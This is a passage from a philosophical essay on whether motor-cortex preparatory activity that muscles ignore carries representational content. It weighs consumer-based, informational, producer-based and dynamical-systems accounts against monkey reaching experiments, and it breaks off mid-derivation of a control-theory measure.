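The claim about shared input has a close parallel in neuroscience. Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that a group of strongly interconnected neurons, which he called a cell assembly, represents a distinct cognitive entity. Buzsáki (2010), in *Neural syntax*, argues that one can say which neurons form an assembly only from the perspective of a reader. For a single neuron as the reader, the assembly is whatever group of inputs arrives close enough together to make that neuron fire, which in the waking cortex means within about 10 to 30 milliseconds. Combinations of inputs that produce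 the same output in one reader are identical for that reader, though another reader may group them differently.

The timing of spikes therefore matters as well as which neurons fire. A reader that adds up its inputs over 20 milliseconds will ignore the order of spikes within that window. A reader with a longer window can combine a sequence of assemblies that the faster one treats separately. Buzsáki offers this account as an alternative to identifying assemblies by what they represent. It supports the step about shared input, but the link between content and success has to come from Millikan and Papineau.

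In the notation used earlier, two states **x** and **x′** are equivalent for a reader when W**x** = W**x′**. This relation sorts all possible states into equivalence classes, each containing every state that gives the reader a particular input. For the muscle in the two-neuron example, each class is a line of states with the same sum. Rest, preparing left and preparing right all lie on the line where the sum is 40. The conclusion of the argument is that content for a reader depends only on the class:

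C(**x**) = g(W**x**),

where C(**x**) is the content of state **x** for that reader and g is a rule that assigns a content to each input.

The rule can assign the same content to different inputs if we sort states by what the reader does instead of what it receives. A muscle that contracts only when its input passes 45 stays relaxed at both 40 and 44, so every state with a sum of 45 or less falls into one class. Every response too weak to startle the sleeping animal also falls into one class. If a reader does not add up its inputs linearly, we can replace W with the function that describes its response.

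Approximately null directions fit this scheme less well. When the muscle weighted the first neuron at 1.1, it received 43 while the animal prepared left and 41 while it prepared right, so these states strictly belong to different classes. They can't be grouped just because the difference is too small for the reader to distinguish, since that rule does not sort states into consistent classes. If a reader cannot reliably distinguish inputs less than 3 apart, it cannot distinguish 41 from 43, or 43 from 45, but it can distinguish 41 from 45. Sorting states by the muscle's behaviour avoids this problem if the muscle has a sharp threshold. The muscle stays relaxed at both 41 and 43, so the two states fall in the same class, and a weak leak adds content only for a reader that acts on it.

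The argument also holds only "in the same circumstances", which can change quickly. If the gain account of pursuit is right, the same preparatory firing has no effect on the eyes while the spot is still and a large effect once it moves. Two states that give a muscle the same input now may also lead the circuit to different states that affect the muscle differently later. deCharms and Zador count a motor plan as represented in motor cortex if the cells there help to turn the plan into movement. On their criterion, preparatory activity can represent something even if the muscle is quiet during the delay.

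### A strong thesis and a modest one

So far the conclusion concerns only content for a particular consumer. Showing that unread activity represents nothing at all requires the further premise that all content is content for some consumer. Millikan's theory includes a similar premise. According to *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery*, a sign in her sender-receiver framework can be an intentional representation only if one system produces it and another uses it. Natural signs, such as smoke as a sign of fire, don't require these two systems.

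With this premise, the argument supports the strong thesis that activity with no reader has no content. A modest thesis, which does not need the premise, is that a reader limits which differences in activity can matter to content for that reader but does not determine what those differences are about. Someone who accepts only the modest thesis agrees that content for a reader has the form g(W**x**), but can hold that causes or history determine g. Millikan and Papineau derive g from the conditions under which the reader succeeds.

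Both sides can agree that only the magnetosome's direction matters, since the bacterium's swimming depends on nothing else about it. Someone who accepts only the modest thesis can still say that the magnetosome represents magnetic north, which it responds to, rather than oxygen-free water.

If the muscle is the only reader of the two neurons, now or later, the strong thesis implies that the difference between (30, 10) and (10, 30) represents nothing. Both states may still represent what the resting state represents, something like "hold still", because each gives the muscle an input of 40, which keeps it relaxed. The modest thesis implies only that the difference has no content for the muscle.

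The second target does respond to this difference. Suppose it shifts the animal's weight to balance the coming reach. The shift that follows (30, 10) works only if the reach goes left, so by Millikan's rule (30, 10) represents a coming reach to the left. If the neurons go to (30, 10) before a rightward reach, the animal shifts its weight the wrong way, and the state counts as an error.

On the modest thesis, the second target allows the difference to matter, but the difference may be about something else, such as the target's position on the screen or where the animal is attending.

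The modest thesis is easy to overstate. Suppose we took it to mean that two states can differ in content only if some reader responds to them differently. Unread states could then never differ in content. A state whose content would be the same whatever the neurons did would hardly represent anything, so this version comes very close to the strong thesis. To stay modest, the thesis has to be about content for a given reader and leave open whether there is any other kind. That version is hard to deny, but it is no argument against theories on which unread activity gets its content from its causes.

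Millikan also requires that differences among representations correspond systematically to differences among the conditions they represent. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, argues that functions alone fix content in her account and that this mapping requirement adds nothing substantive. If he is right, the neat mapping of (30, 10) and (10, 30) onto left and right gives unread activity no content on her theory, because no consumer uses the mapping.

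### One state with several readers

Preparatory activity in PMd is mostly null for M1, but it could still affect PMd's other targets. Proponents of a consumer-based theory must therefore decide whether the activity has a separate content for each reader or a single content determined by all its readers together.

deCharms and Zador choose the relative answer. They ask whether a cone, one of the light-sensitive cells of the retina, represents visual experience, and reply that this depends on which transformation of information one has in mind. When the retina turns light at a single point into a contrast signal, the cone represents the light at that point. When the brain turns visual input into an experience of upward motion, the same cone does not explicitly represent upward motion, because many stimuli that do not move upward also activate it.

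The alternative is to take the union over readers, so that a difference in activity can matter to content if any reader responds to it. Stacking the readers' weight matrices gives a single matrix whose null space contains only the changes that are null for every reader. In the two-neuron example, the muscle's weights (1, 1) and the second target's weights (1, −1) each have one null direction, but together they have none. Any difference between two states of the neurons can therefore matter.

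The union determines which differences can matter to some reader, but it is less useful for deciding what a state represents. For the muscle, (30, 10) means something like "hold still", and for the second target it means that the reach will go left. A content that combined the two would exist only for the experimentalist, because neither reader receives both and nothing in the example depends on the combination. It would also hide where an error lies. If the animal is correct to hold still but then reaches right, the combined content is false, even though the state was correct for the muscle and wrong only for the second target.

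Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, borrows an example from Elizabeth Anscombe that supports the relative answer. The same written list of groceries can serve as a shopping list or as an inventory of what someone has bought. If the list and the bag's contents do not match, the mistake is in the bag when the list is a shopping list, and in the list when it is an inventory.

One reader could use the preparatory state (30, 10) as a record that the target is on the left, and the state is then wrong if the target is on the right. Another could use it as an instruction to reach left, in which case the error is in the movement if the arm goes right. Consumer-based theories therefore fit better with content that is relative to a reader, as "null" is, than with content that is a union across readers. On this reading, a claim about what activity represents is incomplete until it specifies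 the reader.

The drawback of this view is that it gives activity a very large number of contents. Buzsáki counts even a single neuron that fires in response to its inputs as an elementary reader, and a typical cortical neuron sends signals to thousands of others. If each of those receiving neurons gives the activity a separate content, the statement that motor cortex represents a leftward reach is at best shorthand.

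Defenders of the view can reply that not every reader fixes content. In Millikan's framework, the producer and the consumer must have evolved together. Some other versions require that the consumer be able to gain something from its environment by responding to signals, and that it respond with some flexibility. These conditions might exclude most single neurons, but they might also exclude the muscles, since a muscle responds to a given input in much the same way each time. If so, the muscles were the wrong readers to consider, and activity that is null for them could have content even on the strong thesis.

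Consumers are also hard to separate from producers in the cortex, because many areas send signals to each other. Buzsáki allows a reader to be part of the assembly it reads. If motor cortex can read its own preparatory activity, the strong thesis rules out much less than it first seems to.

### Actual, past and possible readers

If a merely possible reader were enough, every difference in activity could have content. For any difference **v** between two states, one can imagine a reader whose weights equal **v**. The difference would change that reader's input by **v** · **v**, the sum of the squared entries of **v**, which is always positive. Even activity in the neuron without an axon could have content, since the neuron could have had one. The strong thesis would then exclude nothing, so its defenders need a stricter condition.

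Proponents of this view could count only readers that the brain could acquire by learning. A reader's response depends on which neurons fire and on the current strengths of its synapses, which Buzsáki emphasises keep changing with recent activity. A direction that is null for a neuron may therefore become potent for it later. But this condition is still very permissive, because it is unclear which differences in motor cortex activity no neuron could learn to respond to.

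A much stricter condition requires a reader to be able to use the activity now. deCharms and Zador seem to accept this when they say that the auditory neuron represents less while the animal sleeps. Yet a vervet's alarm call surely means that a predator is near even if no other monkey is in earshot. Many consumer-based theories explain this by assigning the function to the type of signal, not to each instance. Calls of this type exist because they changed the behaviour of other monkeys in the past, so a particular call can have content even if no monkey hears it.

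Under the historical condition, whether the neuron without an axon represents anything depends on its type. If neurons of its type normally pass signals on, and this one lost its axon through injury, its activity may still represent motion, as the unheard call still represents a predator. If its type never had a reader, its activity represents nothing. So deCharms and Zador's conclusion that it represents only for the experimentalist holds without qualification only in the second case.

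The cursor experiment by Hennig and colleagues separates the two conditions more sharply, because switching to a new mapping could immediately give a reader to a direction of activity that had none. If content requires only a current reader, activity along that direction would gain content with no change in the brain. If content requires a history, the activity would have no content for the new mapping at first and could gain it only as the monkey learned to control the cursor.

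The historical answer is more plausible here. Just after the switch, the cursor may move in the wrong direction because the new mapping uses the activity in a way that the monkey has not learned, and it would be odd to say that the activity misrepresents something. But a defender who gives this answer has to weaken the strong thesis, because if a past reader can give a type of activity its content, some activity that nothing reads any longer may still represent something.

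## The view that unread activity can still have content

Some theories of content give readers a much smaller role, or none. On these theories, activity might get its content from what it reliably correlates with (the informational route), from what the mechanism that produces it has the function of responding to (the producer route), or from being a stored record, whether or not anything consults it (the availability route). These routes are easy to confuse because all three allow unread activity to represent something, but they differ on what preparatory activity represents and when it is wrong.

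### Content as information

Fred Dretske developed the informational route in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restates its main definition. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is whatever the receiver already knows, which may be nothing. The probabilities must reflect a lawful dependence. If two telephones always happen to ring at the same time, the ringing of one carries no information about calls to the other.

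Dretske holds that a signal carries information whether or not anyone knows how to extract it. Preparatory activity could therefore carry information about a target even if no muscle, other brain area or later state of the circuit ever responded to it.

Neurons are noisy, though, and their activity may rarely make anything certain. In the version of the two-neuron example in which one state in ten is wrong, (30, 10) makes a left target 90 per cent likely. Dretske's definition requires a probability of 1, so (30, 10) does not carry the information that the target is on the left. In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, Suppes thinks this requirement is a mistake, but not one that is fatal to Dretske's general plan.

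One of Dretske's reasons for the requirement is that information should survive copying. Suppose that 90 per cent reliability were enough, that PMd indicates the target correctly 90 per cent of the time, and that M1 copies PMd correctly 90 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, M1 indicates the target correctly only 82 per cent of the time. M1 would then carry information about PMd, and PMd about the target, but M1 would carry none about the target because 82 per cent is below the threshold.

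Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, uses a weaker definition, under which a state carries correlational information about a condition whenever it changes that condition's probability. Preparatory activity easily meets this definition because it varies with the coming reach and predicts some of the variation in reaction time and in the movement itself. If correlation were enough for content, the activity would represent all of these.

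Neither definition allows for error. Correlation alone sets no standard by which the activity on a single trial could be wrong, and Dretske holds that false information is not information.

Dretske's 1981 theory explains false beliefs by adding a history of learning. As an animal learns, a structure in its brain acquires the role of carrying certain information. That information is the content of the belief, even when a later instance of the structure fails to carry it. If (30, 10) acquired the role of carrying information about left targets during training, its occurrence when the target is on the right would be an error.

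Dretske's 1988 account ties this role to behaviour. Shea illustrates it with an animal whose internal state correlates with whether a peanut is on its left or its right. Through conditioning, the animal learns to reach left or right depending on that state. The state represents the peanut's location because its correlation with that location explains why it came to control the reach. On this account, activity that never came to control anything through learning represents nothing, however well it correlates with the target.

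Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails. According to Shea, one of his objections is that natural selection often uses correlations weaker than Dretske requires.

### What the producing mechanism responds to

Karen Neander's theory allows for error but does not derive a state's content from how readers use it. Martínez sets out the main proposal in his review of her 2017 book, *A Mark of the Mental*. A perceptual state has the content that C is present if and only if the system that produces it has the function of producing states of that type in response to Cs, because they are Cs.

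Toads snap at small, dark, moving things, most of which are nutritious insects. On Millikan's theory, the perceptual state that triggers snapping represents food, because snapping helps the toad only if it catches food. Neander thinks the state represents a small, dark, moving thing, because the toad's visual system responds to those features and not to nutritional value. If someone flicks a dark pellet past the toad, the state is wrong on Millikan's theory and correct on Neander's.

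Neander offers her theory only for perceptual states, so applying it to motor cortex extends it. Suppose some mechanism in the monkey has the function of putting the neurons in state (30, 10) in response to left targets. The state then represents a target on the left, not a coming reach to the left. The state is wrong if a right target produces it in poor light. If a left target produces it and the arm then goes right, the state is still correct and only the movement is wrong.

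The state also does not represent reaction time, even if it predicts reaction time well, because a mechanism cannot have the function of responding to a reaction that has not happened yet.

Activity in visual cortex also helps to produce the state, so it is less obvious why the state should represent the target instead of that activity. Neander's answer is that a state refers to C rather than Q if it has the function of responding to C by responding to Q, but not the reverse. Motor cortex responds to targets by responding to visual activity, and not the other way around, so on her account the state refers to the target.

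Neander also explains how a state could represent a direction in which the monkey has never reached. A mechanism can acquire the function of responding to a range of conditions at once if similarities among its states mirror similarities among the conditions. If nearby targets produce similar preparatory states, a new target between two familiar ones can have its own state.

### Records that nothing has consulted

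A letter that gives the wrong time for a train is wrong before anyone opens it. Preparatory activity might likewise store the target's position during the delay, before the muscles respond. If it stored "left" when the target was on the right, it would be wrong even if the experimenter cancelled the trial and the monkey never moved.

A consumer-based theory can accept that a neural state has content even when nothing reads it, as long as states of that type usually guide a reach. In the same way, it can accept that a monkey's alarm call has content when no other monkey hears it.

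Such a theory has more trouble explaining a record that nothing in the system can consult. In *Representation and unexploited content*, Cummins and colleagues (2006) call the content of such a record unexploited, meaning that the representation has this content but the system containing it cannot currently use it. They argue that any theory of content fit to support cognitive science must allow for unexploited content, and that teleosemantic theories cannot.

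Robert Cummins's 1996 example of a driverless car, which Shea discusses, suggests how unread activity might get its content. The car steers by a pin that moves along a slot in a card. If the bends in the slot match those in the track, the car gets through without hitting the sides. One could say that the card already represents the track while it lies unused on a table, and that a card with a left bend where the track turns right is already wrong.

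Preparatory activity may have structure of this kind. If the preparatory states for eight targets on a circle form a ring, with the states for neighbouring targets next to each other, the ring resembles the layout of the targets whether or not anything uses the resemblance. But resemblance alone does not settle which state stands for which target. There are sixteen ways to match the states to the targets that keep neighbours together, because the ring can be rotated to eight positions and also flipped. The same state could stand for the left target on one matching and the top target on another. Whether the state is wrong on a particular trial depends on the matching, so something other than resemblance must determine which matching is correct.

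The obvious candidates for what an unread state represents are the target that usually causes it, the target that the mechanism producing it has the function of responding to, and the reach it guides. The first two rely on the informational and producer accounts of content, respectively. The third requires something to read the state, so it can't explain how unread activity has content.

### Why correlation is cheap

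The main objection to the informational route is that correlations are so common that even a single state of a small population carries far more information than anyone would count as its content.

Suppose a state identifies one of eight equally likely targets with certainty. It carries the information that the target is this one, but also that it is this one or the next one round, that it is one of any three including this one, and so on. Of the 255 non-empty sets of targets, 128 include the correct one. The set of all eight adds no information, because it was certain beforehand that the target was in it, so the state carries 127 pieces of information about the target alone. All 127 are true, so we can't use truth to pick out which of them is the content. Dretske accepts that a signal never carries just one piece of information. If it carries the information that something is a square, it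 also carries the information that it is a rectangle.

The state also correlates with everything on the path from the target to motor cortex, including light on the retina and activity in visual areas. Martínez cites the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory. It implies that in a simple causal chain, a state carries at least as much information about a nearer cause as about a more distant one. If carrying more information about something made it a better candidate for what preparatory activity represents, activity elsewhere in the brain would be a better candidate than the target.

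A large population adds many more correlations. Motor cortex activity can vary with where the monkey is looking as well as with its upcoming reach. An experimenter could measure the total number of spikes, the difference between any two neurons' firing rates, or the exact timing of their spikes, and each of these may correlate with something. Shea notes that differences in timing don't help explain what the brain computes unless downstream neurons can detect and use them.

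Structural resemblance is just as common. Shea observes that the pebbles on a London parade ground match the settlements, mountains and rivers of India under some mapping. If any match were enough for content, the pebbles would be a map of India.

If neural activity represented everything it correlates with, "motor cortex represents the coming reach" would mean only that motor cortex activity correlates with the coming reach. The claim would not explain how the activity could misrepresent the reach or help the monkey make it.

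### Whether selection brings the reader back

The usual reply is that selection or design limits what the activity can represent. Natural selection or learning shaped a population to respond to only a few of the many conditions it may correlate with. This answers much of the objection. It also allows for error, because a mechanism can fail to do what it was selected to do.

But selection depends on effects. Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* follows a common definition on which the function of a trait is the effect that explains its selection in the recent past. The function of salivary glands, for example, is to secrete saliva, because the benefits of saliva explain why animals have the glands. A mechanism that responded to left targets by changing the firing of two neurons, with no further consequence, would use energy and bring no benefit, so selection could not favour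 it for that response.

Neander seems to concede this in her own account of functions. She describes response functions as functions "to be caused by something to do something". Many animals, for example, produce the hormone melatonin when the light dims, which is useful only because it makes them sleepy at the right time. If it did not make them sleepy, selection would not favour producing it at dusk rather than at noon.

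If selection favoured the mechanism that produces these states, something must once have responded to states of that type. The reply therefore depends on there having been a reader, but it does not follow that the reader's needs determine the content. The toad's snapping explains why the toad has a detector, and Neander can still say that the detector represents small, dark, moving things rather than food.

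This also limits how far the producer route can support content in unread activity. Suppose that in the monkey's ancestors only the sum of the two neurons' activity ever affected anything, and the difference varied with the target as a side effect. Selection may have favoured the mechanism for its effect on the sum, but not for its effect on the difference. The difference would then have no function and, on Neander's theory, no content. If the difference once affected posture, say, and later lost that effect, it may keep its function for a while.

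Martínez raises a doubt about even the favourable cases. Even if a gland has the function of producing melatonin at night, it does not follow that melatonin has the function of carrying information about the time of day. Melatonin's function may just be to cause sleepiness. Similarly, a mechanism might have the function of producing the state (30, 10) in response to left targets, while the state's function is just to start a certain movement.

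Design may be an exception, because an engineer can build a recorder that nothing ever consults and still intend its marks to mean something. But those marks get their meaning from the engineer, so the exception doesn't cover motor cortex, which nobody designed.

### Exploited and unexploited relations

Shea offers a way to limit which correlations count as content without requiring a dedicated consumer. He begins with exploitable correlational information. A state carries this information about a condition if, within some region and for a single underlying reason, it consistently raises or consistently lowers the probability of that condition. He calls this definition extremely liberal, and it does not require anything to use the correlation.

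A state gets its content from its unmediated explanatory information, which is the exploitable information that directly explains how the system performs its task functions. Task functions are roughly outcomes that the system achieves across varied circumstances and that evolution, learning or survival has stabilised.

Shea illustrates this with a toy machine that moves along a bench to a power source. One component, r, tracks the machine's position, and another, t, tracks the source's position. A third computes the difference, t − r, which sets the machine's velocity. If light falls on the bench from one side, r also correlates with brightness. But r represents position rather than brightness, because position explains the machine's success directly, while brightness helps to explain it only because it varies with position.

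The machine could also have a component that tracks the room's temperature and is connected to nothing else. This component would carry exploitable information about temperature, but the machine would reach the power source just as well without it. A permanently unread direction in motor cortex is similar in this respect. Activity along it may correlate perfectly with the target, but changing that activity would make no difference to anything the animal does. In Shea's terms, the correlation is exploitable but unexploited.

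The comparison has to be with the direction rather than the neurons. Most of the neurons that carry preparatory activity also contribute to the output, so removing them would disrupt the reach even if some patterns of activity across them didn't matter.

Shea is stricter about structure, counting a structural resemblance as exploitable only if the system's processing is sensitive to the relation between states that the resemblance depends on. If nothing responds to how a ring of preparatory states is arranged, the ring fails this test, however closely it resembles the ring of targets. It is also not enough for similarities between neural states to predict reaction times, because, as Shea points out, they can do so even if the brain does not use them in its computations.

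Frances Egan objects that Shea's theory contains a pragmatic element that he does not recognise. Shea disputes this in his 2019 replies to his critics. If Egan is right, the line between exploited and unexploited relations may depend partly on what researchers want to explain. That would matter in borderline cases, but it would hardly support the view that a permanently unread direction has content, since a change in researchers' interests would not give the direction an effect on behaviour.

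Shea presents his conditions as sufficient for content, not necessary, so they do not rule out content that arises from unexploited relations. Cummins and colleagues can still say that an unread record has content that the animal might later learn to use. Shea agrees that learning can make a system sensitive to relations it previously ignored, which he calls potentially exploitable. They disagree about whether learning discovers content that was already there or helps create it. For a ring of preparatory states, learning seems to help create the content, because the ring's structure fits all sixteen matchings equally well until something responds to it.

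## The view that preparatory activity is a cause and not a representation

*Cortical Preparatory Activity* (Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues, 2010) suggests that preparatory activity may not represent any particular feature of the movement. On this account, it puts motor cortex into a starting state, which the circuit's dynamics then turn into the activity that drives the reach.

### Preparation as a starting state

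In a dynamical system, the present state and any outside input together determine how the state changes next. Vyas and colleagues write this as

d**x**/dt = f(**x**, **u**),

where **x** is the list of firing rates in the population, **u** is the input from outside the circuit, and f depends largely on how the neurons connect to each other. Their example is a pendulum, whose state is its position and velocity. It follows a different path when someone releases it from the left than from the right, although f is the same in both cases. In motor cortex, preparing would be like pulling the pendulum to one side and holding it there, and starting to move would be like letting go.

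A starting state can determine a movement even if no single neuron's firing during preparation resembles its firing during the movement. Suppose the firing rates of two neurons, measured relative to rest, start at (a, b). Once released, the state rotates around (0, 0). After it rotates by an angle θ, the first neuron's rate is a cos θ − b sin θ. If one reach starts from (10, 10) and another from (10, −10), the first neuron fires at the same rate while the animal prepares either reach. A quarter turn later, its rate is 10 below rest for the first reach and 10 above rest for the second.

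The first neuron's preparatory rate is a poor guide to its own later firing. Churchland and colleagues simulated a rotating system of this kind with 25 starting states, and the correlation between one unit's preparatory and movement activity was only 0.08. But the pair's movement activity is the sum of two fixed patterns, one scaled by a and the other by b, so the first neuron's preparatory rate gives the exact strength of one pattern.

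### Testing what preparatory activity is tuned for

If this account is right, the population's later activity should predict a neuron's preparatory firing better than the direction or speed of the reach does. Churchland and colleagues tested this with recordings from M1 and PMd in three monkeys. Two monkeys reached in seven directions, over two distances and at two speeds, for a total of 28 kinds of reach. The third made straight reaches and reaches that curved around virtual barriers. The four data sets had 310 single neurons in three of them and 146 units in the fourth.

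The researchers first compared each neuron's tuning before and during the movement. The average correlation was between 0.06 and 0.21, depending on the data set, which is strong evidence against the idea that preparation is a weak version of the movement command. They then predicted each neuron's preparatory firing with a regression of the form

r ≈ b₀ + **w** · **s**,

where r is the neuron's preparatory firing rate for one kind of reach and **s** is a list of numbers that describes that reach. The regression finds the constant b₀ and the weights **w** for each neuron.

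They tried many descriptions **s**. Some were features an experimenter might choose, such as the reach's endpoint, peak speed or initial velocity. Others used principal component analysis to summarise the hand's whole motion or the activity of the muscles. One applied the same method to the movement activity of every neuron except the one whose preparatory firing it had to predict. To score a description, they left out one kind of reach at a time and predicted the neuron's firing for it. A score of 1 meant a perfect prediction, and 0 meant the prediction was no better than always guessing the neuron's average rate.

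The description based on other neurons' movement activity scored highest in all four data sets. Every other description scored significantly lower on average across the three data sets with muscle recordings. The neural description's advantage was larger when the descriptions had more numbers. Among the descriptions with only three numbers, the one using endpoint and peak speed did very well for the two monkeys that reached at different speeds, but not for the monkey that reached around barriers.

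The score stayed at 94 to 97 per cent of its original value when the researchers used only movement activity from after the arm began to move. Earlier movement activity might include the tail end of the preparatory activity, which would make the prediction too easy. After the arm began to move, single neurons' preparatory and movement tuning were almost uncorrelated.

Given this result, preparatory activity could still represent a feature nobody tested. Churchland and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent complex mechanical features of the reach, which the movement activity also represents in a different way. The description based on neural activity could then fit best because every other description left those features out. They also found that one of the other descriptions fitted some individual neurons better, and they think it plausible that some neurons represent a known feature,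 such as the target's location.

### Neurons that only look tuned

Neural activity during the movement also provides evidence about the starting-state account. In 2012 a group led by Churchland reported that the population state in motor cortex rotates during a reach, much as in the two-neuron example, and that models of neurons tuned to velocity produced only weak rotations. Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, found that this comparison unfairly favored the dynamical account. They simulated 200 neurons tuned to hand velocity, each with a different time lag between its firing and the movement. These neurons also produced strong rotations, so rotation alone cannot distinguish the two accounts.

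Michaels and colleagues therefore devised a stricter test. Within each neuron, they swapped the activity recorded for different reach directions until the neurons varied together almost as they had before. In the tuned model, rotations come from the lags between neurons, which swapping preserves, and the rotations survived (p = 0.71). In a dynamical model, rotations depend on each reach having its own starting state across the whole population. Swapping disrupts these states, and the rotations weakened (p < 0.001). They also weakened in recordings from PMd and M1 in one monkey, as in the dynamical model.

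They also trained an artificial network of 200 units to wait through a delay and then produce the velocity of a reach in one of 13 directions. Its preparatory activity cancelled at the output, as in the monkeys. The units' preferred directions changed rapidly after the go signal, so no unit consistently stood for one direction. Yet the population vector traced the reaches accurately, and a standard velocity-tuning model explained 63 per cent of the variance in the average unit's activity.

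The simulation weakens the inference from Georgopoulos's population vector to the claim that motor cortex neurons represent direction, since a network without stable tuning can produce the same result. But the network received the target's position as an input, and its state had to differ between targets for it to reach correctly. The state of the whole network might therefore still represent the target.

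The dynamical account may also apply to some movements better than others. Suresh, Goodman and colleagues did not find the simple dynamics seen in reaching in M1 during grasping (*Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp*, 2020).

### Why the puzzle seems to disappear

If preparatory activity is a starting state, it can strongly affect the reach without representing it, so it is not puzzling that the muscles receive almost none of it. The height from which someone releases a pendulum determines how far it swings but does not represent the swing. Similarly, (30, 10) could lead to a reach to the left and (10, 30) to a reach to the right without either needing a reader to give it content.

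There is some evidence that preparatory activity has this causal role. Churchland and colleagues cite a study in which disrupting the activity delayed the movement.

Even on this view, preparatory activity has a reader. Motor cortex's activity during the reach depends on its preparatory state, so the same circuit reads that state a moment later. Someone who holds that preparatory activity is only a cause has to say that this kind of reading does not create content. A consumer-based theorist such as Millikan could accept the whole dynamical account and still argue that the circuit during the reach is the consumer that gives the preparatory state its content.

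Churchland and colleagues do not claim that the dynamical account excludes representation. They point out that if preparatory activity represented the endpoint of the reach and movement activity represented what the muscles do, some dynamics would still have to turn one into the other. They also use "represent" in a narrower sense than philosophers do. For them, activity represents the endpoint if it is a straightforward function of the endpoint and an experimenter can easily decode the endpoint from it. Activity could fail this test and still have content, because it can have a standard of correctness without a simple relation between firing rates and a feature of the reach.

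### Whether a starting state can be wrong

The representationalist can reply that preparatory states, unlike a pendulum's starting position, can be incorrect. A monkey that prepares a reach to the left when the target is on the right seems to have made a mistake.

Ames, Ryu and Shenoy (2014), in *Neural Dynamics of Reaching Following Incorrect or Absent Motor Preparation*, recorded from motor cortex while monkeys reached for targets. On some trials, the monkeys saw a target and waited for a signal before reaching, and on others they reached as soon as the target appeared. In another version of the task, the target occasionally jumped to a new location, so the monkeys had prepared the wrong reach. The neural activity bypassed the state that the neurons hold during a delay, both when there was no delay and when the monkeys had prepared the wrong reach. According to Abate (2014), in *Researchers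 reveal more about how our brains control our arms*, the researchers had expected every reach to pass through this state. The first response to the target was similar in every condition, and differences appeared about 50 milliseconds later.

The starting-state account therefore needs some adjustment. If motor cortex can produce a reach without first entering the state it holds during a delay, the reach need not start from that state. Ames and colleagues conclude that a brief preparatory step still precedes the movement when there is no delay. That step might set the starting state, in which case the delay only gives the circuit time to settle into some state and stay there.

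The experiment supports the representationalist less than it first seems to. It shows how motor cortex replaces a wrong plan, but "wrong" here might mean only "slow". A state that suits the old target may be far from the activity that the new reach needs, so the change takes time. This explanation depends on distances between states and does not require them to have content. An animal that has prepared nothing may also be slow to reach, but it has not made a mistake. To show that wrong preparation is more than slow, an experiment would have to find an effect that absent preparation does not have, such as sending the arm to the wrong place.

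Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018), in *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task*, found signs that an early plan can affect which reach a monkey makes, and not only when the reach starts. Their monkeys saw two targets on opposite sides of the screen, and on most trials a later cue showed which one was correct. Before the cue, activity in dorsal premotor cortex resembled the plan for one target or the other, almost never a mixture. When the monkeys reached for the wrong target despite the cue, the early plan often predicted the error. For example, a monkey that had first planned to reach right could still do so after a cue to go left.

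Such errors can be common. *Reprogramming movements* reports an experiment in which targets switched position. One monkey succeeded on 88 per cent of trials and the other on 27 per cent. The failures included reaches to the distracting target, but also misses and movements that the monkeys cancelled.

It is less clear that the early plan caused the errors that Dekleva and colleagues observed. The monkeys favoured some targets over others, and a lasting preference could have produced both the early plan and the later errors. The monkeys also could not know which target was correct before the cue, so the plan was more like a guess than a false record of what they had seen.

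Even if the plan caused the error, that would not prove that the plan had content. A key cut for the wrong lock won't open the door, but it does not misrepresent the lock. The preparatory state might be wrong in the same way, because it leads to a reach that does not suit the target. The representationalist needs a reason to count this as misrepresentation, and the most promising one is that content helps to explain what the animal does.

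### What content might explain

Describing preparatory activity as the starting state of a dynamical system leaves open whether it represents anything. In 2021 David Barack and John Krakauer distinguished two ways of explaining cognition. The Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, explains it by the signals that particular neurons pass to each other through their connections. The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, explains it by the states of whole populations of neurons and how those states change. The starting-state account shares the Hopfieldian focus on population states. But Barack and Krakauer regard the spaces in which these states move as representational, and they prefer the Hopfieldian view partly for that reason. Churchland and colleagues use the same style of explanation to avoid asking what the activity represents.

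In 2014, Stephen Butterfill and Corrado Sinigaglia argued more specifically that some motor states represent outcomes, such as grasping a piece of food, and coordinate the parts of an action by doing so. Evidence for such states comes from monkeys that learned to pick up food with ordinary pliers and with reversed pliers, which close when the hand opens. Some motor neurons fired at the same stage of the grasp with both tools, although the fingers moved in opposite directions.

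Preparatory activity for reaching also varies with how the monkey will get to the target, so it is not only about outcomes in this sense. *Structure and variability of delay activity in premotor cortex* reports that preparatory states in PMd were arranged according to both the endpoint and the maximum speed of the coming reach. A representationalist could say the states represent both features, but the dynamical account predicts much the same arrangement, because similar reaches need similar muscle activity and can therefore start from similar states.

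The two accounts differ more clearly when different movements have the same outcome. Suppose a monkey learns to reach for a target on the left both with its arm free and with a weight on its wrist. The two reaches need different muscle activity and so, presumably, different starting states. The dynamics explain how each state produces its movement. The representationalist adds that both states represent the hand arriving at the left target. This would explain why the monkey changes from one state to the other when someone removes the weight, and why it counts as having done the same thing both times.

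A defender of the dynamical account can include more in the system, such as the arm, the weight, the target and the monkey's training. The equations could then explain why each state occurs when it does and why the reach succeeds, without mentioning content. The representationalist can accept this and still object that the equations describe the two reaches separately and leave out what makes them alike. The two sides then disagree about whether the shared content explains why such different states lead to the same outcome, or is only a convenient way to say that they do.

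## What else reads the activity that muscles ignore

The circuit that holds a preparatory state also reads it, since the state shapes the circuit's own activity a moment later. A pattern of activity that has no effect on a muscle now may therefore develop into one that affects it considerably. Showing that a dimension never affects the muscles requires following activity in that dimension forward in time.

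### Following a deviation forward

Control theory has a standard measure for this. Suppose that a circuit obeys the linear equations

**x**′ = A**x** and **y** = C**x**,

where **x** is the population's state, **x**′ is its rate of change, A describes how the neurons affect each other, **y** is what the target receives, and C is the readout matrix (the W of the earlier examples). Now shift the starting state by a small deviation **d**. Because the equations are linear, the shift changes the output at time t by Ce^{At}**d**, where e^{At} is the matrix that carries any state forward by a time t. Squaring this change and adding it up over the movement gives a single number:

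**d**ᵀQ**d**, where Q = ∫ (Ce^{At})ᵀ(Ce^{At}) dt.

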